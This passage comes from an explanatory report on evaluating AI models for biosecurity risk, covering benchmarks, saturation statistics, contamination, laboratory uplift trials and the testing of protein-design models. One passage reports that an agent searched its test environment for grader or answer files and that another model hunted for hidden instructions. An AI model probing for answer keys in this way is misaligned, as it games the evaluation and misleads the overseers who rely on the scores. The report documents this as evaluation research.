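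Reilly and colleagues then selected five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, directing GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had. The model got all five right, and in one task its score rose from 20% to 75%. They ran each hinted task only once, and their company sells data of this kind, so the result needs independent confirmation. If the result holds up, a low score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a model can't help an expert, since an expert could supply the missing hint.

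Agents can also perform a task instead of answering questions about it. In one part of ABC-Bench, an agent with Python and other software must divide a DNA sequence into fragments that could later be joined. A program checks the result, so no grader has to judge it. Cai reports that models that don't refuse can match the median expert on ABC-Bench.

Beam succeeded in 23 of 28 completed attempts at the fragment task, or 82.1%. Reflection excluded two more attempts that ran out of time, which would have lowered the score to 77% if counted as failures. Eleven of the 13 models solved all ten sequences at least once in three attempts. This measure is more generous than the average and suits users who can recognise a successful attempt. The average is more relevant to other users. Reflection cautions that passing the checks doesn't establish that the fragments would assemble in a laboratory.

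Developers have begun to test longer workflows too. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a simulated project that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. GPT-6.2 Astra had to design experiments with harmless organisms, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. OpenAI said it did not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift in this test.

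### Does a model give unsafe laboratory advice?

None of these benchmarks is designed to measure the risk of accidents. Li and colleagues deliberately left most defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, out of WMDP. They intended researchers to use the benchmark when removing hazardous knowledge from models, and didn't want safety advice removed too.

LabSafety Bench, which Zhou and colleagues first released in 2024, directly tests laboratory safety. Its enlarged version has 765 multiple-choice questions and 3,128 open-ended tasks based on 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. The questions and tasks cover biological, chemical and physical hazards, and require models to identify dangers, assess risks and predict the consequences of an action. None of the 19 models tested exceeded 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Commercial models did well on the multiple-choice questions but had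 no clear advantage on the open-ended tasks. These models all predate 2026, and newer ones may do better.

A high score on this benchmark is reassuring, whereas a high score on a misuse test is concerning. Misuse tests should measure a model's best performance, because an attacker may try many times. When testing for accident risk, evaluators should measure what an ordinary user gets with ordinary settings, and how bad the worst answers are. If 95% of a model's answers are safe and errors are independent, a student who asks 20 questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. Whether an accident follows depends on the student's training and supervision, which no question set measures.

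### How benchmarks become saturated

Psychologists developed item response theory to analyse human exams, and it helps to explain why benchmarks stop being useful. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that a model answers an item correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is the item's discrimination, which determines how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly.

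If two models have abilities of 1 and 2, and all items have a discrimination of 1.5, their chances of answering an easy item with a difficulty of −2 correctly are 0.99 and 1.00. On a hard item with a difficulty of 1.5, their chances are 0.32 and 0.68. On a benchmark with 90 of the easy items and 10 of the hard ones, their expected scores are about 92% and 97%. The difference looks small, although the stronger model is expected to answer more than twice as many hard items correctly.

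The amount of information an item provides about a model's ability is *a*²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the chance of success, P, is 50%. For the weaker model, this is 0.49 for the hard item and about 0.02 for the easy one, so an evaluator would need about 20 easy items to learn as much as from one hard item. Items can also be too hard to be informative. In Reilly and colleagues' tests, all five agents failed the same 182 of the 406 criteria and passed the same 31, so more than half of the criteria did not distinguish between the agents.

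To apply the theory, analysts start with a table of which models answered which items correctly. Software then finds the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit the table. If stronger models do worse on an item than weaker ones, its answer key may be wrong. The basic formula assumes that all items measure a single ability and that models don't guess. To account for guessing on four-option questions, analysts can add a minimum success rate of 25%, which would change the chances on the hard item to 0.49 and 0.76. Guessing makes the item less informative because it narrows the gap between the two models.

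In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, an August 2026 report for RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues used benchmark data to study what AI can do now that it couldn't do before. They combined a statistical method, item response theory, with a classification scheme for interpreting the tasks. They found that many tasks are no longer informative, but that a group of tasks still distinguishes between models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that are theoretically relevant to real-world risks.

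This finding qualifies Epoch AI's observation that the publicly described biology benchmarks have all saturated rapidly. A benchmark's average can level off while models are still improving on its hardest items, so an evaluator who looks only at the average would miss those gains. Developers could show them by publishing results for each item, even if they kept the questions secret. However, the link between these gains and real-world risk is still a theory.

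### Contamination and private questions

Models can also score well from memory if the test questions and their answers were in their training data, a problem called contamination. If a model can work out half the answers on a test and has memorised a random fifth of them, its expected score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, which is ten points higher than its ability alone would earn.

Memorised answers raise a model's score, so they may lead a developer to add protections too early, but they won't make a dangerous model look harmless. They are a bigger problem for claims about progress, because a newer model may score higher simply because it has seen more of the test.

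Training can also make a score misleadingly low. WMDP is also a target for unlearning, in which developers try to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model. A model trained to fail those particular questions might retain closely related knowledge, so its low score would no longer support a rule-out claim. Li and colleagues report that attacks failed to recover what their unlearning method had removed, but evaluators would need to check this for any other method.

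Developers can search their training data for benchmark questions and remove them, but the search may miss paraphrases or translations. Evaluators can reword questions or write new ones, which costs money and makes comparison with older scores harder. They can also use unpublished results. Turner describes OpenAI's Bio-Probe, which tests whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 private experimental results from seven academics. A model can't have memorised these from public sources, although 21 results are too few for a precise score.

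Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* argues for taking a benchmark's correct answers from experimental data instead of expert opinion. Evaluators can then set problems that human experts can't yet solve and measure models that have overtaken those experts.

Agents may find answers during the test itself. In the DNA-fragment task, Beam searched its test environment for files whose names suggested graders, tests or expected answers, and another model, Inkling 1T, looked for hidden instructions. Neither found anything useful. Evaluators who give agents files or web access therefore need to check what the agents did as well as whether they succeeded.

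The most common defence is to keep the questions private, which also stops the test from spreading sensitive information. But outsiders then can't check whether the questions are clear, the answers are right or the tasks resemble the step in the threat model they are meant to represent. Li and colleagues published WMDP partly because they thought private benchmarks limited research into measuring and reducing misuse. Epoch AI finds that little is known about the quality of most private evaluations, and doubts that concern about hazardous information fully explains the secrecy.

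Meta used public benchmarks such as WMDP and LAB-Bench, private tests of dual-use skills such as VCT, and private tests closer to harmful work, some of which it wrote. Anyone can examine the public questions, but they are also the most likely to have appeared in a model's training data. The tests closest to harmful work are the hardest for outsiders to check.

A private test set that several developers share reduces one of these problems. Meta and Reflection both used three of the same tests from SecureBio, so readers can compare their models on questions neither company wrote, if both used the same version. Evaluators can also publish a few harmless sample questions, the human baselines and how often expert reviewers agreed on the answers. Readers would still have to trust SecureBio on the quality of the remaining questions, unless it let an independent reviewer inspect them in confidence.

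## Measuring how much AI helps people: uplift studies

Uplift studies test how well people do a task with AI and without it. A benchmark tests only the model, but a person using the model must still ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and do the physical work. The word "uplift" implies that AI helps, which is why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label.

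In the best-known early studies, from 2024, participants wrote plans but did not carry them out. RAND had small teams play attackers planning a biological attack, some with only the web and others with the web and an LLM. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists 15 teams and a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the LLM had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large 64% of the time. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students. The experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, which *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* summarises as at most a mild, non-significant gain.

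Both studies were too small to rule out a moderate effect, and the AI models they tested are long out of date. They also did not show whether a better plan would lead to success in a laboratory.

### How researchers design a trial

Active Site, a US non-profit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran the largest public trial to address that question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports how novices performed over eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The trial also illustrates the main choices in designing an uplift study.

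The threat model determines who should take part. Active Site studied novices, so it recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biology-related fields, so they were new to laboratory work but probably knew more science than the average adult.

The task has to resemble a step toward harm without being dangerous itself. Active Site chose five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three formed the "core" sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.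 They had a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial doesn't show whether they could have set one up.

Researchers must also decide which AI systems to provide and in what form. The LLM group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off, so the trial tested what the models could contribute rather than what a member of the public would have got from them. Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs before learning which group they were in, so the training can't explain a difference between the groups.

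The control group had the internet without LLMs, so the trial measured the total effect of adding AI. Active Site blocked chatbots, AI summaries in search engines, email and messaging. Other trials compare a new model with an existing one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot on a programming task, randomly assigned participants to either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Reflection AI likewise compared Beam with Kimi K3 in a small planning trial.

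With random assignment, only chance can make one group more able or motivated than the other. If participants chose their own group, those already good with technology might all choose the LLM. An independent statistician assigned 77 people to the LLM group and 76 to the internet group using a public source of random numbers, with settings registered in advance so that nobody could influence the assignment.

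Participants inevitably know whether they have an LLM, but the people who judge their work don't have to. In one study, participants submitted samples under secret codes. Two couriers who had no part in the assessment collected them and mixed the two groups' samples together before anyone tested them.

Pre-registration means recording the planned outcomes and analyses before the results are known. It stops researchers from measuring 20 things and reporting only the one that came out well. Active Site registered the trial before participants began. It registered a detailed statistical plan later, but before it knew who was in which group. The researchers then replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. After the trial had ended, they also cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original, because participants had received too little DNA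 to make the original target realistic. They did this before seeing results by group, so they couldn't have chosen the new threshold to favour either group.

A trial is judged mainly by its primary outcome, which in Active Site's trial was completing all three core tasks. This is close to what matters for the threat model, since someone who fails at any of the three can't make the virus. It is also very demanding, which turned out to be a problem.

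Finally, the analysis must account for people who drop out. Hong and colleagues kept all 153 participants in the main analysis and counted the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions as not completing. Removing them could have biased the comparison if, for example, people without an LLM were more likely to give up. The statistical test was one-sided, so it tested only whether the LLM group did better.

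### What the Active Site trial found

Four of the 77 people in the LLM group completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group. The ratio of the success rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62, p = 0.759). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task.

| Outcome | With LLMs | Internet only | Status in the analysis |
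|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | Planned, primary |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | Planned, secondary |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% | Planned, secondary |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | Planned, secondary |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | Planned, secondary |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | Warm-up |

Largely the same people succeeded at each of the three core tasks. If success at each task had been independent of success at the others, about 1.2% of the internet group would have been expected to complete all three, but 6.6% did. One reason is that participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture.

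The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where the difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the control group (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues had planned this second comparison as supporting evidence, but it deserves some caution because having an LLM might have affected who kept attending. They also didn't adjust for testing several tasks. If LLMs had no effect on any of four independent tasks, there would be a 19% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. In a planned exploratory analysis, the LLM group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner than the control group.

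The most widely quoted positive figure came from an analysis that the researchers added afterwards because so few people had completed the core sequence. They fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks, assuming that the effects of LLMs on different tasks are related, so each task's result helps to estimate the others. The model also accounts for differences in participants' skill. The researchers estimated that LLMs multiply the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model's assumptions, the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range and about an 86% probability of being above 1. The estimate for the core sequence is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

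Pooling uses more of the data, so it's a reasonable response to a small number of successes. But researchers who choose a model after a disappointing main result have more freedom than those who commit to one in advance. Hong and colleagues did try several models and got broadly consistent pooled estimates. The 1.4-fold figure is best treated as a prediction to test in the next trial.

The researchers also divided the tasks into smaller steps. For 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the LLM group completed the step. (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17.) The steps aren't independent evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has completed the first four. A few more people getting through the early steps can therefore put one group ahead at every later step. In a model that allows for this, the probability that LLMs helped people get further was between 81% and 96%,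 depending on the task.

Records of how people used the models suggest some reasons for the modest effect. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for DNA assembly they often produced wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. The LLM group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because a video can show careful hand movements. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with LLMs became less confident in them, while people without them became more convinced that an LLM would have helped.

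### What the null result can't exclude

A trial's power is the probability that it will detect an effect that really exists. To compare two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the approximate number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (*z*_α + *z*_β)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *z*_α depends on how strict the test is and *z*_β on the desired power. For a one-sided 5% test, *z*_α is 1.645, and for 80% power, *z*_β is 0.842, so the first factor is about 6.18. Suppose LLMs doubled the success rate from 6% to 12%. The sum in square brackets is then 0.0564 + 0.1056 = 0.162, and the squared difference is 0.0036, which gives about 280 people per group. The more conservative test that Hong and colleagues used would require roughly 310.

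The trial had 76 participants in one group and 77 in the other. With groups of that size, the same formula gives a power of about 36%, so the trial would miss a real doubling nearly two times in three. Hong and colleagues also calculated 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds.

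How much should a null result from such a trial change an evaluator's mind? Suppose the evaluator begins by thinking that a doubling and no effect are equally likely. A non-significant result has a 64% chance of occurring in the first case and a 95% chance in the second, so the probability of a doubling falls only from 50% to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95), or about 40%. (The actual result was slightly stronger evidence than this, because the LLM group did a little worse.)

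The trial was underpowered because the tasks were much harder for novices than the researchers expected. Their pilot work had suggested that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group would succeed, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference with 90% power.

The trial is good evidence against a dramatic improvement with the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a modest one. If 27% of people with LLMs could complete the core sequence, about 21 of the 77 should have done so, but only four did.

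A future trial could gain statistical power without recruiting hundreds more people by giving participants more time or somewhat easier tasks, so that more of the control group succeeds. Detecting a doubling of the success rate from 30% to 60% takes only about 31 people per group. However, results from an easier task may be less informative about the hard step in the threat model.

### Large gains at the computer

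At almost the same time, a second study reported a large effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and computer-based problems from eight benchmarks, several of which evaluators also use to test models alone. The participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks and did no laboratory work.

Accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half, from about 5% with the internet alone to just over 17% with LLMs, which is a very large gain. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16×" more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) with and without LLMs. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 27.7% with LLMs and 5.1% without.

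Novices with LLMs also scored higher than experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The comparison slightly favors the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no LLMs.

The design is less rigorous than Active Site's in some respects. The ten participants without a science or engineering background alternated between working with and without LLMs. This lets researchers compare each person's results in the two conditions, but it isn't random assignment. Another 47 people with a technical background and some programming experience worked on coding problems, usually one each, in only one condition. A few participants found some of the benchmark questions online. None of these weaknesses seems large enough to explain a gap this wide.

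The only benchmark on which LLMs didn't help was a long virology task, where the internet group scored 58% and the LLM group 53%. Zhang and colleagues had given all participants the key scientific paper, so nobody needed help to find it. They also accidentally left out part of the human participants' instructions, and some models refused to answer, so this result is hard to interpret.

On most of the benchmarks, the best LLM alone scored higher than novices using LLMs. On the molecular biology test, for instance, it scored 49%, novices with LLMs 25% and experts 33%. The novices evidently rejected or missed some of the LLMs' correct answers. When a model can already answer a question, a person can do well by passing the answer on, so the uplift measured here partly reflects the model's own benchmark score. Laboratory tasks such as keeping cells alive can't be completed that way.

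### A ten-person pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested practical skill on a much smaller scale. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein over three days. Five had the internet, and the other five had both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. Three of the five people with o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

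If o1 made no difference, a result at least this favourable would still occur about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which would tend to narrow the gap between the groups. After a second attempt, one more person in the control group succeeded, which should bring that group's total to two, but the paper gives three.

Romero-Severson and colleagues don't claim to have shown an effect. They doubt that trials like this can ever be large enough for conventional significance tests, because people vary so much in aptitude and motivation. They prefer detailed observation of where AI helps and where it fails. For example, they observed that an earlier version of the AI system, which could see and speak, kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none, a failure that a pass rate would have hidden.

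They also recommend a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, since AI has little room to improve results on a task that most people can do without it. This is sensible if AI has a huge effect, but Active Site's experience shows that if AI doubles a very low success rate, such a task makes the effect almost impossible to detect. They also propose dividing the task into segments that each participant attempts even after failing an earlier one, which would help in either case because researchers would learn about every segment from every participant.

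### How the results fit together

The three studies don't contradict one another. Active Site's interval for AI's effect on a typical laboratory task runs from slight harm to more than a doubling. The Los Alamos result is compatible with no effect or a large one. Zhang and colleagues measured how accurately people answered questions, and AI can make a person three times as likely to answer a question about laboratory work correctly but only slightly more likely to do the work successfully.

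The evidence is mixed on whether AI helps with mental work but not manual work. LLMs seemed to help most with cell culture, which depends heavily on manual technique. The LLM group gained nothing overall on DNA assembly, even though it includes a design problem that someone can solve entirely at a computer. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' study, participants with programming experience scored 78% on a computer-based DNA-fragment task with LLMs and 17% without them. The two DNA results may differ because of the participants' skills, the tools they had, or the way each task presented the problem.

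Some of the obstacles in the Active Site trial were probably faults in the models' advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, conclude this from the participants' transcripts and report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. If they are right, the gap between knowledge and practice could shrink as models improve, even if people's manual skills stay the same.

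### Trials with trained biologists

Developers run uplift trials too, and usually report them in system cards. In most of these trials, participants write a plan or protocol, which experts then grade. In one of Anthropic's 2025 trials, on acquiring a biological weapon, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with Claude Sonnet 4 1.70 times as high. According to Zhang and colleagues, the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Opus 4 stricter protections. An Anthropic laboratory trial found no evidence of uplift, but with only eight participants it was very unlikely to detect any.

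More recent trials have used experts. The ratio of 1.97 that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 came from participants with PhD-level knowledge of biology. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described further trials with 33 such participants. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with the internet alone, a statistically significant difference. But the judges considered none of the plans fully workable.

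The ratio of those two scores is 1.7, but that doesn't mean Mythos Preview helps less than Opus 4.5. The tasks and control groups differed, and even a perfect score would have given a ratio of only 2.7. A system card should report the scores themselves and their uncertainty.

These results give some support to the idea that experts benefit from AI, but only on written tasks. Nobody appears to have published a controlled laboratory trial with trained biologists, although they may be the first people AI enables to do something dangerous. An organiser of the Active Site trial, writing for METR, says such trials are harder to run because experts are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define when the goal is new research rather than an established procedure, and work that more closely resembles real misuse needs closer supervision. The organiser recommends starting pilots now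 because the methods will take several attempts to get right.

### What forecasters expected

Before the Active Site results were available, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

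| Group | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success with LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest from the actual rates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But their two medians imply that LLMs would multiply the success rate by only 1.3, close to the estimate Hong and colleagues later got from their pooled model. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The virologists may have understood how little LLMs would help while badly overestimating the novices, although with 17 virologists this could easily be chance.

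The survey also asked for the probability that, in 2028, humans would cause a disease outbreak, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That seems a sensible response to one noisy trial that covered only one part of the long process of causing an outbreak. By then, the forecasters had also seen each other's predictions, which may have influenced them.

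They would respond more strongly to a large positive result. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with LLMs and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. In their judgement, a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would slightly more than double the risk.

Few of them expect that result soon. Their median prediction for the LLM group is 7% if someone repeats the trial with 2026 models and 11% in 2030. Progress that slow would be hard to detect, because a trial would need about 510 people per group to distinguish 11% from the internet group's 6.6% with the same test and 80% power. But Parry and colleagues point out that benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters predicted.

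### Running trials while the models change

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant. According to its organiser, writing for METR, that is comparable to the cost of a leading benchmark, with estimates of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Evaluators can reuse a benchmark on new models for almost nothing, but this saves less if the benchmark becomes too easy for new models within months. A trial with 280 people per group would cost about $7 million if the cost rose in proportion to the number of participants. It would probably cost less, because most of the costs are fixed.

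Time and staff are bigger obstacles. A team of four spent more than a year on the trial, most of it designing and piloting tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

The organiser proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from any release. Developers would keep testing each new model with benchmarks, and the trials would show how well those benchmarks predict what people can do. If a trial revealed a problem, the developer could tighten the safeguards on models already in use. The organiser acknowledges that this works only if a release can be reversed and a few months of higher risk are tolerable. It would not work for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall them.

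Rapid releases also change which models participants use during a trial. Active Site gave its LLM group access to GPT-5 in August and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. This is realistic, since a novice outside the trial would also switch to a better model, but it means the results describe a changing mixture of systems. A developer that needs to know about one model would have to keep that model fixed and accept that it will be out of date by the end.

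People in the control group may also use AI. Four of the 76 people in Active Site's internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools to study, though leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. But suppose LLMs double the success rate from 6% to 12%, and a fifth of the control group uses them and gets the full benefit. The control group's rate would rise to 7.2%, and the trial would need about 460 people per group instead of 280. As companies build AI into search engines, phones and office software, a control group without AI will become harder to maintain and less like ordinary life.

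The results of an uplift trial also depend on how well participants use the AI. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed specialists who said that people in the treatment group often use AI less than researchers expect, though some had seen people rely on it too much. Participants may not realise, for example, that they can upload a photograph of an experiment and ask what went wrong. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image, even after the training. Those who used LLMs more, or uploaded more images, were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, so it isn't clear that encouraging heavier use would have helped.

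Most interviewees thought participants in safety tests should be trained to use AI tools or already be familiar with them. How much practice they need depends on whom they represent. A few hours may be enough to represent a casual user, but someone planning an attack could spend months learning what a model does well. A trial meant to find the most that AI could add needs participants with similar practice and models without safeguards, but both would exaggerate the effect in a trial meant to estimate what typical users can do today.

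As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial using models from that year. Reflection AI says its laboratory trials, intended for models more capable than Beam, are at an early stage. The best evidence on how much AI helps novices in the laboratory therefore still concerns models more than a year old.

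## Testing AI tools that design proteins and genomes

Benchmarks and uplift trials mostly concern models that reply in words. A biological AI model that outputs protein sequences can't answer exam questions, and an answer key would be of little use for marking its output because many different sequences can fold into the same shape. Most of these models also can't refuse harmful requests, because they don't take written requests as input. Evaluators have to rely on existing experimental data, the output of other software and, less often, laboratory tests.

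### Comparing predictions with past experiments

Some biological AI models predict how a change to a molecule's sequence will affect its function. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a 2026 article, explains that such predictions increasingly replace trial and error in the laboratory, including some experiments on dangerous viruses. Evaluators can test the predictions cheaply against data that biologists already have.

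Suppose a laboratory has measured how well five variants of a detergent enzyme work. The evaluators hold out these results, meaning that they keep them from the model, and ask it to rank the variants from best to worst. They can then compare the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of variants and *d* is the difference between a variant's two ranks. If there are five variants and the model swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random guessing gives 0 on average.

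A model's score depends on which data the evaluators hold out. Many proteins have close evolutionary relatives, so the model may have trained on a near-copy of a test protein. Holding out whole families of related proteins gives a fairer measure of how the model handles unfamiliar proteins. But it can understate how useful the model is for well-studied organisms, whose relatives are normally in the training data. Which measure matters more depends on the threat model.

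### Judging designs with other software

A newly designed protein has no past experimental results to check it against, but evaluators can have another program predict its shape and compare the prediction with the intended shape. One common measure of similarity, the template modelling (TM) score, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two shapes are identical.

A RAND study of AI agents by Lee and colleagues shows the limits of this method. The agents used ESM3, a protein-design model, to redesign green fluorescent protein, a harmless glowing protein that biologists use as a marker. The researchers looked closely at three designs with high TM scores, meaning that their predicted shapes closely resembled the original's. Only 37% to 55% of the designs' amino acids matched the original. Of 17 amino acids that the researchers considered critical to the protein's function, only two appeared in all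 three designs. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unknown whether any of them would glow.

The program that predicts the shape may also have learned from much the same data as the program that designed the protein, so the two could make the same mistakes. Lee and colleagues sensibly checked the shapes with separate software, but agreement between programs is still weaker evidence than a measurement.

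### Harmless stand-ins in the laboratory

Researchers currently have to make and test a new sequence to find out whether it works. Pannu and colleagues point out that doing this with a dangerous design could cause an accident. The US government has therefore asked researchers to develop "peaceful proxy" evaluations, which should measure the worrying capability accurately while keeping the risk of an accident low. For instance, to test whether a model can make proteins more stable, evaluators could have it redesign a detergent enzyme and then measure how well the new versions survive in hot water.

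Viruses that infect only bacteria are another possible stand-in. Lee and colleagues cite work in which researchers used versions of Evo 1 and Evo 2, two models trained on DNA sequences, to generate genomes for new bacterial viruses that worked in the laboratory. This is strong evidence that AI can help to design a small working genome, but weaker evidence about viruses that infect people, because the models may contain much less information about them. Evaluators face this trade-off with any proxy, since safer proxies tend to be less like the real hazard.

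### Which capabilities to test for

Pannu and colleagues' article, published in *PLOS Computational Biology* in May 2025, proposes a list of capabilities that evaluators should look for. They based the list on a 2024 US policy on risky biological research, which named the experimental outcomes that call for a risk assessment. The policy's first category has nine outcomes, including making a pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or more resistant to treatment. The second has four, all involving pathogens that could cause a pandemic. For each outcome, Pannu and colleagues described AI capabilities that might help bring it about. For research that makes a toxin more potent, for example, the capability is designing toxic molecules or proteins.

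This method benefits from the many years scientists and officials have spent debating which experiments are dangerous. But the policy was written mainly with laboratory work in mind, and an AI model might create a risk that no experiment on the list resembles. Pannu and colleagues call their examples illustrative, not exhaustive. Most were still prospects at the time, and researchers had fully achieved and validated only one, which concerned viral variants that evade immunity.

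Pannu and colleagues argue that tests should focus on capabilities rather than lists of named pathogens. Modern biotechnology can move traits between organisms, so a test tied to a list could miss a dangerous trait in an unlisted organism and give false reassurance. They accept that lists are easy to follow and remain useful for controlling access to the organisms themselves. But a test of a capability still has to use particular proteins or organisms, and a model that does well on one may do badly on another, so evaluators would probably need to test several examples of each capability before drawing general conclusions about it.

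If time is limited, Pannu and colleagues would start with the second category, because a transmissible pathogen can spread far beyond the people first exposed, while a toxin's harm is self-limiting. They acknowledge that this differs from traditional biosafety, which focuses more on common, less serious accidents.

The capabilities on the list are too general to test directly. Evaluators have to turn each into a task suited to the type of model, since a program that predicts protein shapes needs a different task from one that writes genomes. They also have to decide in advance what score would be too high and what the developer would do about it. Pannu and colleagues don't propose thresholds, but a developer might commit, for example, to restricting access if a model's rank correlation on a certain set of harmless viral proteins exceeded 0.6.

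When they wrote, they knew of no published third-party biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers, had signed a voluntary commitment to evaluate their systems before release, but it didn't define the dangerous capabilities signatories should look for. Academic norms also favour publishing a model's code and weights, which leaves developers few options if a later test gives a worrying result.

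### Checking a precaution: Evo 2

As a precaution, the developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, then tested whether the model performed poorly on such viruses. According to Pannu and colleagues, the biosecurity evaluation reused ProteinGym, an existing benchmark for protein design and predicting how well altered proteins function.

The desired result here was a low score on ProteinGym, where developers usually hope for high ones. A low score alone would be ambiguous, because the model might be bad at predicting the effects of mutations in general, or the experimental data might be too noisy for any model to predict. The evaluators therefore need to compare it with the same model's score on proteins it was allowed to learn about. If the model's rank correlation were 0.5 for bacterial proteins and 0.05 for proteins from the excluded viruses,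 leaving out the viruses would be a plausible explanation for the gap. If the two figures were 0.1 and 0.05, the test would provide little evidence of whether the precaution worked.

The ideal comparison would be with an otherwise identical model trained on the viruses. But training a second large model is expensive and would create the capability that the developers wanted to avoid.

Even a convincing result would apply only to the tasks tested and to the model as released. Later training can weaken the protection gained by leaving data out. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that some other measures would hold up better than data filtering against powerful coding agents. It still recommends filtering as one of several layers of protection.

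### Ranking tools by expert judgement

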